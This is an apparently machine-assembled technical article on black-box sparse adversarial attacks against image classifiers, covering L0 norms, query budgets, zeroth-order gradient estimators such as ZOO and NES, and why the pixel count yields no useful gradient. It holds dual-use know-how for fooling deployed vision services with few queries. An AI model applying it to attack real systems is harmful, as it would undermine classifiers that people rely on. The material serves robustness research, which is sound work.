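# Gradient estimation for black-box attacks that minimise the number of changed pixels

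## Background: adversarial examples, ways to measure a change, and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on them concerns image classifiers, which are programs, usually neural networks, that name what a picture shows. A sparse attack looks for alterations that change very few pixels. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the classifier's answers. Many black-box attacks estimate a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image pushes the classifier most strongly toward a wrong answer. This is hard to combine with a sparse attack because the number of changed pixels is a count, which has no useful gradient.

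### Classifiers, margins and gradients

To a computer a colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel holds three colour values, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. Write $x$ for the whole list and $d$ for its length. A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ scores, $f_1(x)$ to $f_K(x)$, and returns the class with the highest one:

$$\text{class}(x) = \arg\max_{r} f_r(x).$$

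The raw scores go by the name of logits, and a further formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If $y$ is the correct class, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the others:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

If a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a score of 5.0 for "cat" and 3.5 for "fox", the highest-scoring wrong class, the margin is the difference, 1.5. If the margin is negative, the classifier has made a mistake, so an attacker can use the margin as the loss, the quantity the attack tries to reduce.

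An adversarial example is then an image $x + \delta$, with a small perturbation $\delta$ and all colour values still between 0 and 1, for which

$$m(x + \delta) < 0.$$

This describes an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer will do, whereas in a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made the network AlexNet label different photographs "ostrich" by changing them in ways a viewer can hardly detect, and found that the altered images often fooled other networks too.

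The gradient of the margin collects its rates of change, one for each colour value:

$$\nabla m(x) = \left(\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute all $d$ entries of the gradient together by running the network once forwards and once backwards (backpropagation). In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the gradient once, moving every colour value by the same tiny amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a step the size of the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record was enough to change a network's answer. They argue that a network behaves almost linearly, so the effects of the tiny changes add up to a total that grows with the number of inputs. A sparse attack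 changes too few pixels to benefit from this, so it has to change each one by a large amount, but the gradient describes the effect of small changes.

### Four ways to measure a change

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the measure. The usual ones belong to a family called the p-norms:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is L1, the sum of the absolute changes. With $p = 2$ it is L2, the straight-line distance. As $p$ goes to infinity it approaches L-infinity, the largest absolute change. L0 is the number of entries that change, regardless of the size of each change. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, and L0 is not a true norm, though researchers call it one out of habit. Doubling a nonzero perturbation would double a true norm, but it leaves L0 unchanged. The set of entries that a perturbation changes is called its support.

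For example, a perturbation might raise one pixel's red value by 0.6, lower its green value by 0.3 and raise a second pixel's blue value by 0.2. Its L1 is 1.1, its L2 is √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.7, and its L-infinity is 0.6. Its L0 is 3 if we count colour values and 2 if we count pixels. The table compares it with two other changes to an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers.

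| Change | L0 (pixels) | L0 (colour values) | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three colour values in two pixels, as above | 2 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every colour value by 1/255 | 50,176 | 150,528 | 590 | 1.52 | 0.004 |

The order of the changes depends on the measure. The change to the whole image has a smaller L2 than the change to one pixel, even though its L0 is the largest possible. An attacker who minimises L2 in the hope of changing few pixels can therefore end up changing nearly all of them, as in the bottom row.

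### Pixels or colour values

The two L0 columns define different problems, and papers use both. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes. They regard an attacker who can alter only one colour plane as unrealistic. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), an older attack they compare with their own, counts each colour separately, so one pixel can contribute up to 3. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) also count colour values in *σ-zero*. An image from the CIFAR-10 dataset is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 1,024 places to change when counting pixels and 3,072 when counting colour values.

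The number of changed pixels can't be converted to the number of changed colour values by multiplying by three, because a changed pixel may have one, two or three changed values. Suppose that an attacker can succeed either by changing all three colour values of one pixel or by changing only the red value of two pixels. The first option changes fewer pixels (1 against 2) but more colour values (3 against 2), so the better option depends on which count the attacker is minimising. Fifty changed colour values can be spread over anywhere from 17 to 50 pixels, and a limit of 50 pixels allows up to 150 changed colour values.

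Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, call the two settings "not directly comparable", and their measurements give an idea of the gap. Their attack, Sparse-RS, proposes random changes and keeps one only if the measured loss falls. They report robust error, the share of all test images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack, including those it already got wrong before. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand L2 perturbations, changing 24 pixels brought the robust error to 85.7%, while changing 24 colour values brought it to 63.4%. On a network trained against L1 perturbations, the figures were 81.0% and 38.3%. Much of the difference must come from the fact that 24 pixels contain 72 colour values, but a result that gives "L0 = 24" is still close to meaningless unless it states which unit it counts.

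### The smallest change, or any change within a budget

Papers on sparse attacks also mix two tasks. One is to find the smallest perturbation that succeeds:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) < 0.$$

This is the problem of Cinà and colleagues and of Carlini and Wagner, and the natural way to report it is a typical size, such as the median number of changes over the test images. In the other task somebody fixes a budget of $k$ pixels in advance, and the attack has to succeed within it:

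$$\min_{\delta} m(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_0 \le k.$$

Here the natural measure is the success rate or robust error at that $k$. Croce and colleagues take this approach, with 50 or 150 pixels on ImageNet.

Given the smallest perturbation found for each image, one can count how many fall below any given $k$, as Cinà and colleagues do. Going the other way requires rerunning the fixed-budget attack with different budgets. Comparisons across the two tasks need care, because a method that keeps shrinking its perturbation after it has succeeded spends effort that does not improve its score on a fixed-budget test. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks under a fixed pixel budget, makes this point about σ-zero. It reports that at the usual budgets σ-zero and an older attack, PGD0, leave 1.8 to 5.8 times as many CIFAR-10 images unbroken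 as the strongest available ensemble of attacks. However, PGD0 is itself a fixed-budget attack, so the mismatch of tasks cannot be the whole reason.

The two tasks also use the pixel count differently. In the minimum-size problem, the attacker minimises the count itself, which has no useful gradient at any step of the search. Under a fixed budget, the attacker minimises the margin, which does have a gradient, and the count only limits which changes are allowed. The attacker must still choose which $k$ pixels to change.

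### What the attacker can see

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to submit inputs and receive labels or confidences. In work on sparse attacks, "white-box" in practice means only that the attacker can compute gradients.

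A black-box attacker cannot see the classifier's weights or gradients. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the classifier's output scores. In a hard-label attack, also called decision-based, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Only an attacker with scores can tell that the cat's margin has fallen from 1.5 to 0.1, because the predicted class is "cat" throughout. Real services often fall between the two. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, give the example of Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned scores for only a handful of top classes, and those scores were not probabilities.

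In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or borrows a substitute model whose gradients they can compute, then uses it to craft images that fool the substitute, hoping they will also fool the target. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) object in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that such attacks need information about the training data and that defenders know how to weaken them. They also argue that deployed systems rarely reveal scores, which would make the hard-label case the most realistic.

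### Why queries are the cost that counts

An attacker without access to weights or gradients can learn about the target only by querying it, one image at a time. Each query takes time and, on a commercial service, money. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image filter from the company Clarifai that cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, or about $2,400 for an attack with a million queries. Evaluations therefore set a query budget. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (2020) defines it as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as a failure. Croce and colleagues allow 10,000. That limit rules out some older sparse methods. CornerSearch, for example, needs eight queries per pixel for its opening phase, or about 400,000 for an ImageNet picture.

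Attackers need many more queries when they can see less of a classifier's output. Ilyas and colleagues measured this with targeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier, letting every colour value change by up to 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker could see all the class probabilities, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million with only the top label. At Clarifai's price, the cost per image rises from about $28 to about $6,500. These were dense attacks, and later methods need far fewer queries, so the ratios between the figures are more useful than the figures themselves.

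Comparing black-box with white-box attacks requires deciding how many queries a gradient step counts as, and researchers have not settled on a number. Cinà and colleagues count a forward pass and a backward pass as one unit each, so a gradient step counts as 2. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so the same step counts as 3.

### Why study sparse changes without gradients

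Robustness researchers mostly own the models they test and could use gradients, but there are reasons not to. A gradient may be unavailable because the model contains a step with no derivative or belongs to somebody else, and computing one takes extra work. A more serious concern is gradient masking, in which a defence flattens or scrambles the gradient but leaves the classifier as fragile as before. A test that relies on gradients then overestimates the model's robustness. For this reason, the current standard test for pixel-sparse robustness, an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack, combines two gradient attacks with Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, each of the three attacks is the best member on some models and falls far behind the ensemble on others.

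Estimating the gradient from scores can run into the same problem. Brendel and colleagues point out that random noise inside a model spoils numerical estimates, and that some forms of training make the scores flat around each image, so estimated gradients vanish along with true ones.

Cinà and colleagues argue that L0 attacks can reveal weaknesses that the more common L2 and L-infinity tests miss. Croce and colleagues support this with a CIFAR-10 result in which a network trained against L2 perturbations still misclassified most images once an attacker could freely set 24 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Some attackers also have to keep their changes sparse, such as those disguising malware, who can alter only a few features of a file before it stops working. L0 has nevertheless long been a minor topic in black-box research. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 20 recent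 black-box attacks and classified CornerSearch as "non-traditional" because the usual categories assume L2 or L-infinity.

Blind trial is hopeless because there are more than $10^{170}$ ways to choose 50 pixels out of 50,176, and a typical budget allows 10,000 queries. The attacker has two functions to work with. The classifier's loss is unknown but mostly smooth, so the attacker can estimate its slope from queries. The number of changed pixels is known exactly, but it either stays constant or jumps as the image changes, so it has no slope to follow. The open question is what should guide the search towards changing few pixels.

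## How a gradient is estimated from queries, and how well it ranks pixels

An attacker who cannot compute a gradient can approximate it by altering the image slightly and recording how the scores change. A formula that approximates a gradient from function values alone is called a zeroth-order estimator. Some estimators change one colour value at a time, and others change all of them at once in a random pattern. For the same number of queries, the two kinds are about equally accurate overall, but their errors fall in different places, which matters to an attacker who must choose a few pixels to change.

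### Changing one colour value at a time

The coordinate-wise estimator raises a single colour value by a small amount $h$, lowers it by the same amount, and divides the difference in loss by $2h$:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which can be the margin, and $e_i$ is a list of zeros with a one in position $i$. Suppose the cat photograph has a margin of 1.5 and $h$ is 0.0001. If raising one red value by $h$ gives a margin of 1.49992 and lowering it by $h$ gives 1.50008, the estimate is −0.00016/0.0002 = −0.8. If the classifier were exactly linear, raising that red value by 0.5 would lower the margin by 0.4.

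Chen, Zhang and colleagues used this formula for the attack in *ZOO* (2017), with the same $h$ of 0.0001. The error from the curvature of the loss shrinks in proportion to $h^2$, but if $h$ is too small, rounding in the scores obscures the difference. The main problem is the number of queries, two per colour value. The network they attacked takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so one full gradient needs 536,406 queries. An image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 301,056. An attacker can halve the number of queries by comparing each raised value with the unaltered image (a forward difference), but the error then shrinks only in proportion to $h$.

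ZOO estimates 128 entries of the gradient at a time, updates those 128 values, and then picks another 128. On ImageNet it also restricts the perturbation to a 32 by 32 grid, which it enlarges to the size of the image. Even so, the untargeted attack ran for up to 1,500 rounds, or 192,000 gradient entries. At two queries per entry, that is 384,000 queries, compared with the 10,000 that is a common limit today.

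### Changing every colour value at once

Ilyas and colleagues obtained the query counts in the previous section with natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that perturbs the whole image with random noise. It adds a noise pattern to the image, subtracts the same pattern, and weights the pattern by the difference in loss. With $q$ patterns the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\big[L(x+\sigma s_j) - L(x-\sigma s_j)\big]\,s_j,$$

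where every entry of $s_j$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise (0.001 in their experiments). The cost is $2q$ queries, whatever the size of the image.

A cheaper variant appears in Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*. It compares each perturbed image with the unaltered one:

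$$\hat g = \frac{d}{\nu Q}\sum_{j=1}^{Q}\big[L(x+\nu u_j) - L(x)\big]\,u_j.$$

The directions $u_j$ have length 1, so each of their entries is very small, and the factor $d$ compensates for this. The unaltered image needs only one query, so using $Q$ directions takes $Q+1$ queries, whereas NES would need $2Q$. With the chosen value of $Q = 20$, that is 21 queries instead of 40.

Suppose there are three colour values, the true gradient is (−0.8, 0.1, 0.2) and the noise pattern is (0.5, −1.2, 0.9). A single pair of queries gives the slope of the loss along the pattern, which is −0.4 − 0.12 + 0.18 = −0.34. Multiplying the pattern by this slope gives the gradient estimate (−0.17, 0.41, −0.31). A small step against the estimate lowers the loss, because the estimate's inner product with the true gradient is 0.34², and a square cannot be negative. But the estimate is useless for ranking the colour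 values. It puts the first one last, although that value affects the loss at least four times as much as any other, and it gives the third the wrong sign.

### How much noise the estimate contains

More patterns reduce the error, and for a linear loss with gradient $g$ the amount is easy to work out. In that case each pair of queries contributes exactly $(g \cdot s)\,s$, and entry $i$ of this is

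$$(g\cdot s)\,s_i = g_i s_i^2 + s_i\sum_{l\neq i} g_l s_l.$$

The first term averages to $g_i$, the quantity the attacker wants, and has variance $2g_i^2$. The second term averages to zero, but it contains the effect of every other colour value in the image, and its variance is $\|g\|^2 - g_i^2$. The two terms are uncorrelated. Adding their variances and averaging over $q$ patterns gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_i) = \frac{\|g\|^2 + g_i^2}{q}, \qquad \text{so the standard deviation is about } \frac{\|g\|}{\sqrt q}.$$

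The noise in an entry therefore depends on the length of the whole gradient and hardly at all on the entry itself, so an unimportant pixel receives about as much noise as an important one.

The same variances give the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On average their inner product is $\|g\|^2$, and the squared length of the estimate is $\|g\|^2(1 + (d+1)/q)$. Hence

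$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{q+d}}.$$

Published bounds are consistent with this. *Composite Online-to-Nonconvex Conversion with Optimal Oracle Complexity* (2026) analyses a two-query estimator with directions of length 1. Its bound on the typical size of the estimate grows with $\sqrt d$, and the number of queries for the whole search grows in proportion to $d$, which the paper states is the best possible dependence. *Faster Gradient-Free Proximal Stochastic Methods for Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) compares random Gaussian directions with the coordinate-wise formula. The error bound for Gaussian directions contains a term proportional to $d$ times the largest possible squared gradient, which shrinking the step does not remove. The coordinate-wise bound has no such term because that formula measures every entry, which takes many more queries.

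### A dense step on ImageNet

An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $d$ = 150,528 colour values, and 10,000 queries are enough to test $q$ = 5,000 noise patterns at two queries each. The cosine between the estimated and true gradients is then about 0.18. A step along the estimate therefore makes about 18% as much progress as a step of the same L2 length along the true gradient, which is still useful.

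Dense attacks can work with much less accurate gradient estimates. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took the true gradient of an ImageNet network, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of its entries and drew the other signs at random, so that about 60% were correct overall. A single step that moved every colour value by 0.05 according to these signs made the network misclassify more than 60% of 1,000 images. An estimate from the 5,000 patterns above would have about 57% of the signs correct if the gradient were evenly spread over the image.

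Attackers also don't normally spend the whole budget on one estimate. In the same paper, NES used 100 queries per step under the L-infinity limit, which by the formula gives a cosine of only about 0.014 on that network. The attack still succeeded on 78% of images within 10,000 queries, because over many steps the errors partly cancelled while the small useful parts added up.

### Ranking the pixels

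The estimate is a poor guide to which colour values matter most when the gradient is spread evenly. Each entry of the gradient then has a size of $\|g\|/\sqrt d$, or 0.26% of the gradient's length, while the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of $\|g\|/\sqrt q$, or 1.4%. By the usual approximation, the largest of 150,528 noisy entries lies about $\sqrt{2\ln d} \approx 4.9$ standard deviations from zero, which is near 6.9%. An attacker who keeps the 50 largest entries of the estimate is therefore selecting them mostly by their noise.

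This would do no harm in a perfectly even gradient, since no colour value would be better than another. But suppose one colour value has ten times the even share, or 2.6% of the gradient's length. Noise alone pushes about 50 entries past 5.1%, so that is roughly the cut-off for the top 50, and that colour value has only about a 1 in 25 chance of passing it. The attacker would need as many patterns as there are colour values to reduce the noise to the size of an entry in an even gradient, which takes 301,056 queries. The coordinate-wise estimator measures every entry directly with the same number of queries.

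The table therefore compares the two estimators on the sparse task itself. It assumes that the loss is linear and that the gradient's entries follow a bell curve around zero. The attacker selects 50 colour values and moves each by the same amount in the direction that seems best. The last column gives the average effect per colour value, in units of the root-mean-square gradient entry.

| How the attacker chooses 50 colour values | Queries | Average effect |
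|---|---|---|
| The 50 largest entries of the true gradient | – | 3.8 |
| The 50 largest among 5,000 random ones, measured one at a time | 10,000 | 2.9 |
| 50 at random, measuring only their signs | 100 | 0.8 |
| The 50 largest entries of the random-direction estimate | 10,000 | 0.7 |

For choosing which pixels to change, 10,000 queries on random directions do slightly worse than choosing blindly and spending 100 queries to learn which way to move each value. Using the 10,000 queries to measure 5,000 colour values one at a time does four times better, even though it leaves 97% of the image unexamined. For a dense step, the random-direction and coordinate-wise estimates are equally good, each with a cosine of about 0.18 with the true gradient. The random-direction estimate is worse for choosing pixels because it has errors everywhere, and sorting by size brings the largest errors to the top.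 The coordinate-wise estimate avoids this problem because unmeasured pixels are never ranked as important.

With the same step size $h$, changing one typical colour value moves the loss about 1/388 as much as changing all of them in a random pattern. If a service rounds its scores, the smaller change can disappear entirely. The attacker can enlarge $h$ to make it visible, but then measures the average slope over a longer distance.

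In the bell-curve example, random directions keep 18% of the best possible effect for both the sparse and the dense attacker, but the dense attacker can tolerate the loss more easily. Moving every colour value by 0.05 according to the noisy signs lowers a linear loss by about 2.8 times the gradient's length, while moving the 50 truly best colour values by 0.5 each lowers it by only 0.25 times that length. A dense attack with a poor estimate thus has about eleven times the effect of a 50-value attack with a perfect one. The sparse attacker can make up for a bad choice only by changing more pixels, which is what they are trying to avoid. Choosing pixels therefore requires a more accurate estimate than taking a dense step.

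Combining the same answers differently would barely help. *Prior Convictions* shows that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, the standard method for fitting unknowns to linear measurements, and that least squares is optimal if nothing else is known about the gradient. In the ImageNet case, least squares would raise the cosine from 0.179 to 0.182. Getting a much better estimate from the same answers requires an assumption about what the gradient looks like.

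### Reusing earlier estimates

One such assumption is that the gradient changes slowly as the attack proceeds. *Prior Convictions* reports that the true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so discarding the old estimate at every step wastes queries.

The paper's bandit attack tries to increase the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is. It keeps a running guess of the gradient. In each round, it tries two slightly different versions of the guess, using one query for each, and shifts the guess towards the version that raises the loss more. It then moves the image a small step along the updated guess, which it carries into the next round. With attacks limited to a fixed L-infinity distance and 10,000 queries, the bandit attack had a failure rate of 11.6%, compared with 22.2% for NES, and used about the same number of queries on average.

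If the gradient did not change during the attack, combining every estimate would be equivalent to making one estimate with the whole budget, which is the 5,000-pattern case worked out above. Reusing earlier estimates can therefore help an attack with 50 patterns per step rank pixels almost as well as in that case, but not better.

Croce and colleagues built a version of the saliency-map attack JSMA that works at this limit, making all its measurements at the original image and adding them to one growing estimate. After every 10 queries, it changes the $k$ pixels with the largest estimated gradient and checks whether the classifier is fooled. They found this stronger than re-estimating the gradient at the altered image, as expected from the argument about noise. Sparse changes also make old estimates inaccurate sooner. *Prior Convictions* found that successive gradients stay correlated for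 steps with an L2 length of up to 4, whereas switching 50 pixels from black to white is a step of about 12.

### Assuming that neighbouring pixels are alike

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, and *Prior Convictions* found that their gradient entries are too. Averaging the gradient over square tiles left it pointing in much the same direction. The paper's full attack therefore keeps one number per colour for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels. Combined with the running guess, this reduced the failure rate to 4.6% and the average number of queries from NES's 1,735 to 1,117.

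The gain follows from the noise formula. Tiling divides the number of unknowns by 36, from 150,528 to about 4,200. With 5,000 patterns, the cosine between the estimate and the tiled gradient rises to about 0.74. If the tiled gradient is spread evenly over its entries, each entry is now 1.5% of the gradient's length, against noise of 1.4%, so even the ranking of tiles becomes somewhat informative.

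All 36 pixels in a tile receive the same estimate. A budget of 50 pixels covers one tile and part of another, and the attacker cannot use the estimate to choose between pixels in the same tile. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a single influential pixel among its 35 neighbours, so its tile may not stand out.

Tiles are more useful as a first pass. An attacker could find a promising tile with relatively few queries, then use 216 more to measure each of its 108 colour values. ZOO's importance sampling is similar. It divides the image into 8 by 8 regions and samples more of its next coordinates from those where the perturbation has changed the colour values most. This works only to the extent that influential pixels lie close together.

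### Assuming that the gradient is concentrated

A sparse attacker would benefit most if a few entries dominated the gradient. Suppose that the entries for 50 colour values are equal in size and the rest are zero. Each of the 50 is then 14% of the gradient's length, twice the largest noise entry in the ImageNet case, and sorting by size finds nearly all of them. In general, $s$ equal entries exceed the largest noise entry once $q$ is above about $2s\ln d$. For $s = 50$ that is about 1,200 patterns, or 2,400 queries.

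Compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering a long list with few important entries from a small number of combined measurements, exploits this directly. Grapiglia and McKenzie (2025), in *Fully Adaptive Zeroth-Order Method for Minimizing Functions with Compressible Gradients*, use it in an algorithm called ZORO-FA. It perturbs all variables by $+h$ or $-h$ at random and records the resulting slopes $y$. If $Z$ is the matrix of (rescaled) random signs, the slopes are approximately $Z$ times the gradient, and the algorithm looks for a sparse list that explains them:

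$$\min_v \|Zv - y\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_0 \le s.$$

The gradient estimate has at most $s$ nonzero entries, so the method both selects colour values and estimates their slopes. Each attempt takes about $b\,s\ln d$ queries, where $b$ is a user-set constant. With $b = 1$ and $s = 50$, an ImageNet picture would need about 600 queries. If the resulting step does not lower the loss enough, ZORO-FA doubles $s$ and repeats the estimate. If the number of queries would reach $d$, it switches to forward differences for every variable, so it still makes progress when the gradient is not sparse.

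The guarantee is much weaker at this scale than the figure of 600 suggests. With $d = 150{,}528$ and $s = 50$, the condition that Grapiglia and McKenzie use for reliable recovery requires $b$ to exceed roughly 2,300. That means about 1.4 million queries, nine times as many as measuring every colour value by forward differences. Such constants are often pessimistic, and the method may work with a far smaller $b$, but the proof does not guarantee that it will on ImageNet.

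Image classifiers may not satisfy the sparsity assumption either. ZORO-FA's theory requires the gradient's entries, sorted by size, to fall off faster than $1/j$, where $j$ is the rank, so that the 500th largest is below 0.2% of the gradient's length. In an evenly spread gradient, every entry is larger than that. *Prior Convictions* examined the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images on one conventionally trained network. It found no significant sparsity in individual colour values, nor after re-expressing the gradients in wavelets or principal components, two common ways of making image data compact. This suggests that compressed sensing has little sparsity to exploit, though other networks may differ, particularly those trained to resist attacks.

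Another approach assumes that the solution is sparse, without assuming that the gradient is. *New Insight of Variance reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding* (2026) combines estimated gradients with hard thresholding, which sets all but the largest $k$ entries of a vector to zero. Its random directions change only a randomly chosen subset of the variables. A subset of one variable gives coordinate-wise measurement, a subset of all the variables gives the usual random-direction estimator, and the user can choose any size in between.

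*Optimization over Sparse Support-Preserving Sets* (2025) explains that, for smooth, strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction, no gradient-free method can make the number of queries it needs independent of $d$ without further assumptions. The paper proves that the number need not grow with $d$ if the number of nonzero entries is limited. It also notes that an earlier result of this kind, from the 2022 work that introduced the subset estimator, left a potentially large error that never vanishes. A classifier's margin is not strongly convex, so the proof does not carry over directly to images.

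## Why the pixel count has no useful gradient, exact or estimated

The estimators in the previous section approximate the slope of the classifier's loss. A sparse attacker also wants to lower the number of changed colour values, but applying the same formulas to that number gives either zero or noise. The counts below are of colour values unless pixels are mentioned.

### The derivative, one colour value at a time

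The count is a sum with one term for each colour value:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} c(\delta_i), \qquad c(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = 0,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $\delta_i$ is not zero, a small enough change keeps it nonzero, so its term in the pixel count stays at 1 and has derivative 0. If $\delta_i$ is zero, a step of any size $t$ raises the term from 0 to 1. The slope over that step is $1/t$, or $-1/t$ in the other direction, and its magnitude grows without limit as the step shrinks, so the term has no derivative at zero.

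The example perturbation in the first section changes three colour values, including a red value that it raises by 0.6. Shrinking the red change to 0.3 and then to 0.001 leaves the count at 3. The count drops to 2 only when the red value returns to exactly its original level.

The flat part is larger still when the attacker counts changed pixels rather than individual colour values. Once one colour value in a pixel has changed, the other two can change without affecting the count, so the count's derivative is zero for all three. To lower the count, the attacker has to restore every changed value in the pixel to its original.

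Adding the count to the loss does not give the count a slope either. Suppose the attacker minimises the margin plus 0.1 times the count, and raising a certain red value lowers the margin at a rate of 0.8, as in the earlier example. Raising that value by $t$ lowers the margin by $0.8t$ but adds 0.1 for the changed pixel, so the total falls only if $t$ is above 0.125. Raising it by 0.5 would lower the total by 0.3, but any increase smaller than 0.125 would raise the total. An attacker who tests only very small changes would therefore leave the red value alone.

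### Subgradients

Mathematicians have extended the derivative to functions with kinks and jumps. A list of slopes $v$ is a regular subgradient of a function $f$ at $\delta$ if

$$\liminf_{\delta' \to \delta} \frac{f(\delta') - f(\delta) - v\cdot(\delta' - \delta)}{\|\delta' - \delta\|} \ge 0.$$

This means that the straight line with slopes $v$ does not rise above the function near $\delta$, apart from an error that becomes negligible compared with the distance from $\delta$. The absolute value $|t|$, for example, has no derivative at 0, but every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient there.

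*A Block Coordinate Descent Method for Nonsmooth Composite Optimization under Orthogonality Constraints* (2023) works this out for a single term of the count. Away from zero, the only subgradient is 0. At zero, the fraction becomes $(1 - vt)/|t|$, which goes to infinity whatever $v$ is, so every real number is a subgradient. Wu, Pan and Bi (2018), in *KL property of exponent 1/2 for zero-norm composite quadratic functions*, give the result for the whole list:

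$$\partial\|\delta\|_0 = \{\,v : v_i = 0 \text{ wherever } \delta_i \neq 0\,\}.$$

Two other common definitions, the limiting and the proximal subgradient, lead to the same set, so choosing a different definition does not help.

The set of subgradients gives no basis for choosing one pixel over another. Every changed value has slope 0, and every unchanged value can have any slope. A step along a nonzero subgradient alters only unchanged values, so it can only raise the count.

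Zero belongs to the set at every $\delta$ because every point is a local minimum of the count. A small enough change cannot turn a nonzero entry into zero, so it cannot lower the count. *Generalized Subdifferentials of the Sign Change Counting Function* (2013) uses this local-minimum property in deriving the set. Finding zero in the set normally indicates a possible minimum, but here every perturbation passes that test.

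*Every critical point of an ℓ0 composite minimization problem* (Feng and Wu, 2019) studies the sum of the count and a loss. Near any point, the count either stays the same or rises by at least 1, while a continuous loss changes only slightly. If the attacker picks any set of entries to change and minimises the loss over them, the result is therefore a local minimum of the sum. With $N$ entries there can be up to $2^N$ such minima, one for each set. The theorem assumes a convex loss, and a classifier's margin is not convex, but this part of the argument needs only continuity. An attacker could pick 20 colour values blindly, adjust them until the loss stops falling, and arrive at a point that no small change improves. *Exact continuous relaxations of l0-regularized criteria with non-quadratic data terms* (2024) shows that, in a related family of problems, the best solution is always a strict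 local minimum, but the number of strict local minima grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The same difficulty arises with a fixed budget, $\|\delta\|_0 \le k$, which Wu and colleagues also analyse. Their result implies that once a perturbation uses the whole budget, the search stalls if the gradient is zero on the $k$ values already changed. The condition does not involve the other values, even if changing one of them would work far better.

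### Putting the count into the estimators

The table shows what the estimators from the previous section return for the count. Here $s$ is the current count, $h$ is the step for a single value and $\sigma$ is the strength of the random noise.

| Estimator applied to the count | Changed colour value | Unchanged colour value |
|---|---|---|
| Central difference, one value at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Forward difference, one value at a time | 0 | 1/h |
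| Central difference, noise on every value | 0 | 0 |
| Forward difference, noise on every value | (d − s)/σ times a random number | (d − s)/σ times a random number |

When $s$ values have been changed, raising or lowering an unchanged one gives a count of $s + 1$, so the central difference is zero. The forward difference compares $s + 1$ with $s$, so with ZOO's step of 0.0001 it gives a slope of 10,000 for every unchanged value. Gradient descent would then lower all of these values, which changes the whole image.

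Random noise from a normal distribution alters every colour value, and the chance that it exactly cancels an existing change is zero. Both images in an NES pair therefore have a count of $d$. The same holds for the average over all noise patterns $u$, which is the function whose gradient NES estimates:

$$F_\sigma(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta + \sigma u\|_0 = d \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ and every } \sigma > 0.$$

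This smoothed count is constant, so its gradient is exactly zero, and even a perfectly accurate estimate of it is useless. A minor exception arises if the attacker clips noisy values to the range from 0 to 1. Negative noise then leaves an originally black value unchanged, which reveals only that the value was black.

The forward version compares a noisy image with the current one and returns

$$\frac{\|\delta + \sigma u\|_0 - \|\delta\|_0}{\sigma}\,u = \frac{d - s}{\sigma}\,u.$$

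For a CIFAR-10 image with $d$ = 3,072, a count of 20 and a step of 0.01, the estimate is 305,200 times the noise pattern. The pattern averages to zero, so the estimate is pure noise. Averaging $Q$ estimates divides the noise by $\sqrt Q$, so reducing it to 1 per entry would take about 93 billion patterns. A smaller step increases the noise, and a step of 0.001 multiplies it by ten.

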